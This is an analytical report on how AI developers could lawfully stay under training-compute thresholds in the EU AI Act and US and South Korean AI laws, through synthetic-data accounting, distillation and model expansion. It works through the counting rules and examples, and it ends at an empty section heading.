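# Regulatory arbitrage around AI thresholds and definitions

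## The fixed triggers in AI law and why they can be avoided

Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully rearranging an activity to get lighter legal treatment while keeping its substance much the same. Banks and taxpayers have practised it for decades. It has become an issue for artificial intelligence because legislators have tied the duties in recent AI laws to specific facts: how much computation went into training a model, how much revenue its developer has, what role a company plays, and what a product is for. A company may be able to change its duties by changing one of these facts and little else.

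The European Union draws the line between ordinary general-purpose models and models "with systemic risk" at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Two language models that perform equally well can therefore face different rules if one took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the other 1.01 × 10^25. Both developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its guidelines on the AI Act, publish a summary of the training content. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the additional duties that only the second developer has, which are to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The notification is due within two weeks, according to PPC Land's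 *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

The two models differ by about 2 percent in training compute. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, training either model in a week would take more than fifty thousand A100s, and the 2 percent difference is the work of roughly a thousand. Heim and Koessler also estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which means it grows 2 percent in about five days. Testing the two models would probably not reveal this difference in compute.

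The threshold is somewhat flexible. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut, and the Commission can itself designate a model below the threshold as upper-tier. Without that designation, though, the first developer owes none of the extra duties.

### Arbitrage, evasion and drift

On the usual account, from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), arbitrage exploits the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. The gap exists because lawyers have to label transactions, as "debt" or "equity" for instance, and no set of labels matches the economics exactly. In AI, the substance is what a model can do, who can use it and what harm could follow, while the legal treatment is the set of duties that comes with the label.

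Avoiding a threshold is regulatory arbitrage only if the legal treatment changes while the substance stays the same. Suppose a developer has planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but stops at 9.9 × 10^24 to stay out of the EU's upper tier. If it accepts a weaker model, the substance has changed too, so this is not arbitrage, and the threshold has arguably done some good. If it makes up the lost ability by some means that doesn't count toward the threshold, this is arbitrage.

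Evasion, by contrast, means breaking the rule and hiding it, as when a developer uses the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 9.9 × 10^24. Inspections, whistleblower protections and penalties for false statements work against a company that lies, but they do very little against one that describes its arrangement truthfully. To deal with the truthful company, a regulator needs a better-drafted rule or the power to disregard the arrangement.

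Models can also drift below a threshold because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train them. A developer may need only 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach an ability that took 1.2 × 10^25 two years earlier. The new model then falls below the threshold that its predecessor exceeded, without anyone intending it. Heim and Koessler treat this as gradual technical progress and not as circumvention, which seems right. The test is whether the developer would have made the same choice if the threshold had not existed. A regulator who sees a capable model just under the threshold can seldom tell, because most techniques that lower the compute count also save money.

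Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is hard to game. For a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute generally means a less capable model, and so a less risky one. The qualifier carries the argument. Hold the architecture and algorithm fixed and the only way under the line is indeed a weaker model, but a developer bent on arbitrage would change something else. Their own paper cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning, one of those improvements, usually took around 1 percent of the main run's compute. (That figure is from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into this later stage.)

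### Why legislators use numbers anyway

A trigger like 10^25 FLOP is a bright-line rule, meaning that whether it applies depends on a fact someone can check. A standard, such as "models that pose serious risks", leaves the judgment to an official or a court. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. With a rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge decides afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the matter and pick the number, while a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it, including a driver guessing what a court will think. Kaplow therefore favors rules where the same situation comes up often, and standards where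 cases are rare and unlike one another.

That reasoning gives less support to a numerical threshold in frontier AI, since few companies train the very largest models. But many more need to know that they are *not* covered, and a company near the threshold needs to know before it spends money on training. California's legislators had this in mind when they passed SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), provides for a yearly review of its definitions. The reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how easily it can tell, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

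Heim and Koessler defend compute on much the same grounds. A developer can estimate it in advance at little cost, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning trade secrets. They concede that risk estimates and capability tests track danger more closely, but both are harder to carry out, and capability tests can't be run until a model exists, so neither suits a first filter.

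The same certainty lets a developer plan a training run that ends at 99 percent of the limit. Under a standard, a company near the line cannot be sure which side it is on, so it has some reason to leave a margin or simply comply. The last 1 or 2 percent of compute adds almost nothing to the model, but crossing the limit triggers all the upper tier's duties at once.

Kaplow's speed limit also has these features, but it is still fairly hard to get around because speed is closely tied to the danger and the only way to stay under 55 is to drive slower. Compute is less closely tied to the danger. It is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so a developer may find a way to reduce compute without reducing capability as much, or to reduce capability without reducing risk as much.

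### The triggers now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained using more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that exceeded the same threshold and cost over $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

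SB 53 became law after SB 1047 had failed, and other states have copied its design. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly trained and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one has some basic duties. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

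The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Some summaries still give that figure, but it is out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on March 27, 2026. The definitions in the new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follow California's almost word for word. The third state was Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds an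 annual audit by an independent third party.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists two further criteria: state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a system must meet all three.

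At the federal level, the United States so far has only a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. The text dated July 22, 2026 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by spending on AI as well as by revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), an earlier draft applied a $50 million revenue minimum to every frontier developer. The July text applies it only to large frontier developers.

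The EU also has a lower tier for general-purpose models. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The EU's rules for such models have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

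| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP and able to generate text, audio, images or video | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | Over 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | As above, plus notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
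| California SB 53, frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; critical safety incidents reported within 15 days | In force |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | As above, plus revenue over $500 million | As above, plus a published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, regular reports on risks from internal use | In force |
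| New York RAISE Act, as amended | California's two tiers | Close to California's, but 72 hours for incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | Effective January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's two tiers | Close to California's, but 72 hours for incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement and undergo a yearly independent audit | Effective January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
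| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and potential for broad impact, all together | Risk management over the system's whole life; incident response, with a first report within 24 hours | In force; most investigations and fines deferred for at least a year |
| US FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations. Large developer: also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Large: published safety framework and yearly audit. Very large: also assessment by a licensed verifier | Bill |

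The legal effect of the compute threshold varies by jurisdiction. In the three American states, a model at or below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, whatever its capabilities. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that they do, so the Commission can still apply the rules to a model below it. In South Korea, a developer below the threshold falls outside the rules, and one above it may too. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that when the law took effect the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria.

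The fines are small compared with the cost of a training run on this scale, so they alone would hardly make avoidance worth the trouble. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum at $1 million per violation in California, and at $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Jie gives a ceiling of 30 million won, about $20,300, in South Korea. The duties themselves are probably the stronger motive. In California, a large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, which makes each promise in it enforceable, and in Illinois such a developer will have to give an auditor access to unredacted files.

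### What a developer can change

As these triggers are worded, a developer can try to avoid them by changing the compute count, the model's origin, the company's role or the product's description.

SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies. It doesn't count the computation a finished model uses to answer requests, so a developer can shift work there and make the model more capable without adding to the total. A company can also start from a model that someone else trained, or train its own on another model's outputs, in which case much of the computation will have taken place in someone else's run.

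Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York act. Whether the act covers a company can therefore depend more on who trained the model than on who earns money from it. Moving the training into a small subsidiary is of limited help because the $500 million test includes affiliates.

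The remaining factor is how the product is described. PPC Land quotes an example from the Commission's guidelines in which a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is not a general-purpose model because, although it produces text, it is competent only at transcribing speech. That classification depends on what the model can do, which a regulator can test. SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output", and design depends partly on what the developer intended. The main evidence of that intent is likely to be documents the developer wrote.

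## How training compute is counted and what the count leaves out

Developers estimate how many operations went into training a model, since no regulator has a tool that measures this directly. They base the estimate on either the model's design or the chips used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each method and rules on what to include in the total.

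### The two formulas

The architecture-based method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works out how every parameter should change (the backward pass), which takes about four more. A finished model makes only forward passes when it generates text, so each token it writes takes about 2 × P operations.

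In one of the Commission's examples, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula omits the extra computation that long texts require, but this seldom changes the result much. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the two methods for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

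The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips actually reach. For language models U is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. In another of the Commission's examples, Nvidia H100 chips run for a total of 370,000 hours at 50 percent utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so the training compute is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

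A provider may use either method, or a different one, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. If it reports 9.6 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.25 × 10^25. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had first proposed a tighter margin. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 percent. A wide margin makes sense for an estimate made before training ends, but a provider whose records later show 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, whatever it estimated at the start.

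The provider must first estimate compute before the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities, and must include any later training it plans. If the total exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period starts then, so the Commission may learn of a model months before it exists. If the total is lower, the provider must keep tracking compute during training and throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the method.

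### What belongs in the total

Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes total training compute as the computation used in methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The European Commission turned this into a general rule, with listed exceptions, that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly updates its parameters.

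| Use of compute | In the EU total? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes | Each directly updates the parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may look the same as other public data |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes | The earlier compute carries over |
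| Training reward models, or the teacher in distillation | No | Applies even if the developer trained them itself |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |

The Commission has no separate rule for failed training runs. If the developer discards the weights and keeps only what its engineers learned, the exception for research appears to apply. If the developer continues training from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy counts toward the final model's total. Erben and colleagues recommend the same division. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute to find a better training method and count only the run that uses it.

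Waste is counted more strictly for synthetic data (text that a model has written for use in training). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards everything, it may leave out that compute. The count therefore depends on someone's judgment of whether a poor batch was a failed experiment or the rejected part of a successful one.

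Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the ones that scored well. Most of the compute can go into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move in games against itself and only about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. They would count both. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to require counting both as well, though its guidelines don't mention these attempts by name.

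Developers often build a separate reward model to score attempts during reinforcement learning, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticises this kind of omission, because the quality of the reward model largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. Epoch AI also points out that developers now use models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and scoring rules, and that counting rules do not clearly cover this work.

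California's SB 53, in the copy published by AGORA, is much less detailed than the EU rule. The count "shall include" fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications" by the developer, so it covers later training about as well as the EU rule does. But the definition doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded runs or reward models, and it gives no formula or margin of error. A developer could reasonably argue that generating data is not training, though a court might answer that "include" introduces a minimum rather than a complete list.

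### A model just under the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) on 16 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4 percent below the EU threshold.

One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and the developer generated them privately with a 400-billion-parameter model. The 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP includes training on these tokens but not generating them. Generating them takes only forward passes, which use 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. This raises the total to 1.04 × 10^25, and the developer now has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. It could have generated about 500 billion tokens before reaching the threshold. If it had generated ten tokens for every one it kept, generation alone would have used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total would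 be 1.76 × 10^25.

Had the developer downloaded the same trillion tokens from a public collection, it could have left out the 8 × 10^23 and stayed below the threshold with an identical model. The Commission doesn't specify who must have published the data, or when, so a developer could publish its own synthetic data and then train on it. That would be regulatory arbitrage, though it would also give competitors a free dataset. The Commission could reply that its general rule covers all compute that contributes to capabilities. Its guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

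Some in the industry wanted synthetic data left out of the count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission to the consultation, argued that a synthetic dataset is rarely used in full in the final training mix, and that developers cannot isolate the compute behind the part they use. Counting the discarded samples too removes some of this difficulty, because the developer no longer has to trace which ones were used. Erben and colleagues also had doubts about counting synthetic data, because other developers can reuse it much as they reuse human writing, and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. However, they acknowledged that recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation.

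Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as its pre-training, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. In the example above, 8 percent was enough to change the outcome.

### Where judgement enters

The first formula depends on P, the number of parameters, which can be counted in two ways for many current models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network. The example model might have a trillion parameters in total and use 100 billion of them per token. Using the total, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^25, nearly ten times the threshold. The AI Office's draft defined P as the parameters active in each forward pass. The final version defines P as the total, but limits the formula to "dense" models, which use all their parameters every time. For other models, the provider must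 use the general method of counting the operations in each pass, which depends on the active parameters. Counting only active parameters is better because the threshold concerns operations performed. It also allows a developer to enlarge a model without raising its count, provided the number of active parameters stays the same.

Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the length typically doubles the speed. A developer can save time and money this way but cannot lower its compute count, because the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A provider can still underestimate its count by mistake if it mixes precisions in the hardware formula. For example, if it enters the peak speed for 16-bit numbers but measures utilisation against the higher 8-bit peak, its estimate will be half the true figure.

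A developer might lower its count further by abandoning floating-point arithmetic. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, while SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could argue that integer arithmetic doesn't count only under the EU rule. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with one-bit operations and additions. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce the example from 9.6 × 10^24 to about 2.6 × 10^23. But they derive 0.16 from energy use, not from a count of operations. That fits badly with the rule that all operations count equally, and a provider would be unwise to rely on it.

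The choice between the two formulas can matter more than any of this. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for published models that allowed both, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. One reason is that chip logs can include work the Commission lets providers leave out, such as repeating a calculation to save memory. They advised requiring both estimates and using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the example's hardware estimate were 1.4 times 9.6 × 10^24, the mean would be 1.14 × 10^25 and the model would be over the threshold. The Commission instead lets the provider pick one method, and a provider that calculates both and reports the lower may still be within the 30 percent margin.

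Then there is the question of where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. If the example model had used no private synthetic data, a round of reinforcement learning a year after release, costing 5 × 10^23 FLOP, would still bring it to 1.01 × 10^25. Splitting the work into two runs doesn't help if the second starts from the first one's weights, since their compute carries over. (Training a new model on an old one's outputs is different, and distillation has its own exception.)

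The choice of counting rule can change a combined model's total tenfold. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each, the total under the Commission's rule is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest of the ten, because they argued that such a model draws on abilities its parts already have and doesn't necessarily gain new ones. They conceded that a developer could use their rule to hide compute among many components. The Commission's rule prevents this but overstates what some combined models can do.

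### Self-reported figures and how to check them

The company makes all these choices first, and it has an interest in the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of verifying reported compute.

According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used, and the AI Office can request it. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier may be exempt, which weakens the check on a developer that releases its model freely and keeps its compute just under the threshold. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand information from any provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and request measures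 up to a recall. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the heavier duties still apply from when the model met the condition, even if the Commission finds out later.

To check a declared compute figure, a regulator would want the number and type of chips, the training time, the utilisation rate, the active parameters and the token count. It could then run both formulas and ask the developer about any large gap between the results. Erben and colleagues also propose comparing a model's test scores with its declared compute and investigating models that do unusually well. That would produce false alarms, because a model trained with a more efficient method would also score unusually well for its compute.

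Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, which provides evidence of compute use that is independent of the developer. Ansari rates this as the most readily available form of monitoring, but one company's records don't cover a developer's own data centers or work split among several clouds. Erben and colleagues caution that the Commission's legal authority to obtain such records is unclear. Nvidia's H100 chips also contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

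At 50 percent utilisation, the example's main training run takes about 5.4 million H100-hours, and generating the synthetic data takes another 450,000. Even complete billing records would show only that the developer paid for those extra hours, not whether it used them to generate private training data, which counts, or to generate public data or run a failed experiment, which don't. To find out, the Commission would need the developer's internal logs and someone able to interpret them.

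California gets less information about training compute. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to include the training compute, and a developer that estimates its own total at or below 10^26 operations doesn't have to file one.

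## Distilling and enlarging existing models

A developer can use an existing trained model to build another with less compute than training from scratch. In distillation, the existing model (the teacher) supplies the training signal for a new and usually smaller model (the student). In model expansion, the developer adds parameters to a small model and continues training it. Developers use both methods mainly to save money, but either can leave the new model with a lower recorded compute total than its abilities would suggest.

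### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a language model reads a passage, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and receives a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the token that actually did. If the next word is "Paris", then "Lyon" and "banana" are equally wrong. In distillation, the teacher reads the passage too and produces its own probabilities, perhaps 90 percent for "Paris", 4 percent for "Lyon" and almost nothing for "banana". The student trains to match them. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study led by Apple researchers, use this penalty for each token:

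L = −Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

Here p_T(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p_S(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The penalty is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Ordinary training is the special case where p_T is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. With a teacher, the student also learns that "Lyon" was a better guess than "banana", so it learns more from each token. This is one explanation of why distillation works, but Busbridge and colleagues mention several others and say that researchers have not agreed on one.

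The teacher can also generate text for the student to train on. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can do it with another company's model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) groups distillation with two reinforcement learning methods under the term "model reuse". In kickstarting, a trained agent gives demonstrations to a new one, which may outperform its teacher. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier agents to train a new one quickly.

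### How expansion works

To expand a model, a developer trains a small one, builds a larger network and copies the small model's parameters into part of it. The added parameters can be derived from the old ones or start from fresh values. The larger network then learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, expanded models reached the same performance as ordinary ones with about half the compute. Training the small model took only 1 percent of the total compute.

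Enlarging an existing model reduces the total number of training operations, whereas distillation moves some of them into a different model's training run. In the EU, the compute used to train reused weights counts toward the larger model's total, so a developer can't hide the first stage of an expansion. Pistillo and Villalobos had identified splitting the work into two stages as a possible loophole in President Biden's executive order, which didn't say whether to add the stages together. Two newer state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act (Senate bill *S. 8828*), count the original training run and later modifications together.

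Enlarging an existing model can still save compute. A model that would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch might take 8 × 10^24 by expansion and fall below the EU threshold with the same abilities. This is hard to call arbitrage, though, because a developer with no threshold to worry about would also want to halve its training compute.

### How much compute the two techniques save

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about 10, and that model expansion can cut it by 20 to 76 percent. They took both figures from other researchers' experiments.

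| Technique | Experiment | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | TinyBERT, from Google's BERT | Student 7.5 times smaller |
| Distillation | DistilBERT, from BERT | Student 40 percent smaller |
| Distillation | Orca (13 billion parameters), from ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| Distillation | MiniMA, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 | 50 times less compute |
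| Distillation | MiniLLM | Same performance as undistilled models with 60 percent less compute |
| Kickstarting | Reinforcement-learning agents, 2018 | Same performance in 9.6 times fewer steps |
| Reincarnation | Reinforcement-learning agents, 2022 | 10 to 15 times to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times to surpass it |
| Expansion | LiGO, on BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium | 45 and 23 percent |
| Expansion | Mango, on DeiT-B, GPT-Base and BERT-Base | 76, 60 and 39 percent |

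These models are old and tiny by current standards. BERT dates from 2018, and its base version has about 110 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the 100 billion active parameters in the previous section's example. The 76 percent figure comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier. The table's highest figure for expanding a language model is 60 percent.

A more basic problem with the tenfold figure for distillation is that several of the experiments behind it show that the student was smaller than its teacher, or took less compute, without showing that it was as good. The student should be compared with an equally capable model trained without a teacher. Among the distillation results, only MiniLLM's is clearly based on that comparison, and its 60 percent saving means 2.5 times less compute. The kickstarting and reincarnation results do compare equal performance, but for agents rather than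 language models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their figure were not designed to measure compute savings, and they call for more precise estimates. Ansari nonetheless cites their paper when listing distillation among the threats to compute thresholds.

Busbridge and colleagues measured when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and compared how well the students and ordinarily trained models of the same size predicted text. Distillation was more efficient only when the student's training compute stayed below a certain amount, which grows with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough data and compute, ordinary training did at least as well. If a developer would have to train a teacher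 for just one student, they advise training the student directly.

They also found that a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past some point, the student cannot match the teacher's predictions and ends up worse than it would have been with a weaker teacher. This capacity gap limits how much of a very large model's ability a developer can transfer to a small one, at least by this method. The experiments don't cover everything developers do now, such as having the teacher write out worked solutions, and the largest models tested are still small next to the ones the thresholds target. But the results give little support to a flat tenfold saving.

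### An unreleased teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student model below the threshold. They say the plan's success depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they look at models that a company keeps to itself.

Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. It generates 2 trillion tokens of text, which the developer keeps private. The student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's 2 trillion.

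| Step | Calculation | FLOP | In the student's EU total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| Writing 2 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the student | 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| **Student's recorded total** | | **8.5 × 10^24** | |

The student's total is 15 percent below 10^25. If the teacher's training counted, it would be almost 1.3 × 10^26.

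The rule on private synthetic data leaves the developer little room by limiting how much text the teacher model can generate. The total reaches the threshold once the teacher has generated 2.75 trillion tokens, including any the developer throws away.

Matching the teacher's probabilities would take even more compute. The teacher would have to process all 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. The European Commission doesn't say whether a teacher's probabilities for human-written text are "synthetic data", but its general rule is to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which suggests that it would count the teacher's compute here.

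The arrangement also makes sense only for a developer that has another use for the teacher, such as internal research or supplying data to a family of students. Nobody would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP just to keep one 50-billion-parameter model out of the EU's upper tier.

### What the laws say about the student

Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing about model reuse in the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines later settled the point in the developer's favour by excluding the compute used to train a teacher. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), gives the opposite rule, that the count for a distilled or quantized model must include the compute behind the original. That is correct for a quantized model, which is the original with its numbers stored less precisely. It is also correct for a student made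 by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what is left, since the guidelines count the compute behind reused weights. But the guidelines' annex contradicts it for a student that starts from fresh weights, as in the example.

The exclusion may not last. The Commission notes that its list of excluded items may change as technology evolves, and it can revise its guidelines without new legislation. A court could also rely on recital 111, which counts the compute used in activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities. If the developer had built the teacher only to train this student, the teacher's training would seem to fit that description. The Commission could also designate the student if its capabilities were high enough. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping the teacher in-house may not exempt it from the AI Act.

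In California and New York, the student's 8.5 × 10^24 operations are less than a tenth of the threshold. The teacher is above it, so the company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training the teacher, and if its revenue is over $500 million, it has to manage the risks of using the teacher internally. But it has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model, and to report only incidents that involve one, so neither requirement covers the student it releases to the public.

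New York's act might not reach the company, because it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and the company could keep its teacher model elsewhere. California's SB 53 has no such express limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### Two proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to deal with model reuse. One is to apply the heavier duties to any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the developer has released the teacher. The other is to divide the threshold by the expected compute saving. With a tenfold saving, the threshold for a distilled model would fall to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. For expanded models, they suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the 76 percent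 saving.

Covering students of covered teachers would bring the example's student under both EU and American rules. Dividing the thresholds by ten would cover it only in the EU, because 8.5 × 10^24 is still below the divided American threshold of 10^25. Dividing can also cover students whose teachers are below the original threshold, which the first remedy cannot. However, if the true saving is 2.5 times, as in the MiniLLM comparison, dividing by ten would put many ordinary models in the upper tier because they had a teacher.

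Pistillo and Villalobos thought that regulators could cope because, by their count, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. They conceded that distillation is cheap enough for that number to grow quickly, and noted that a team of six had built Orca. Training compute is rising about fourfold a year, so their count is now well out of date.

### New York's distillation clause

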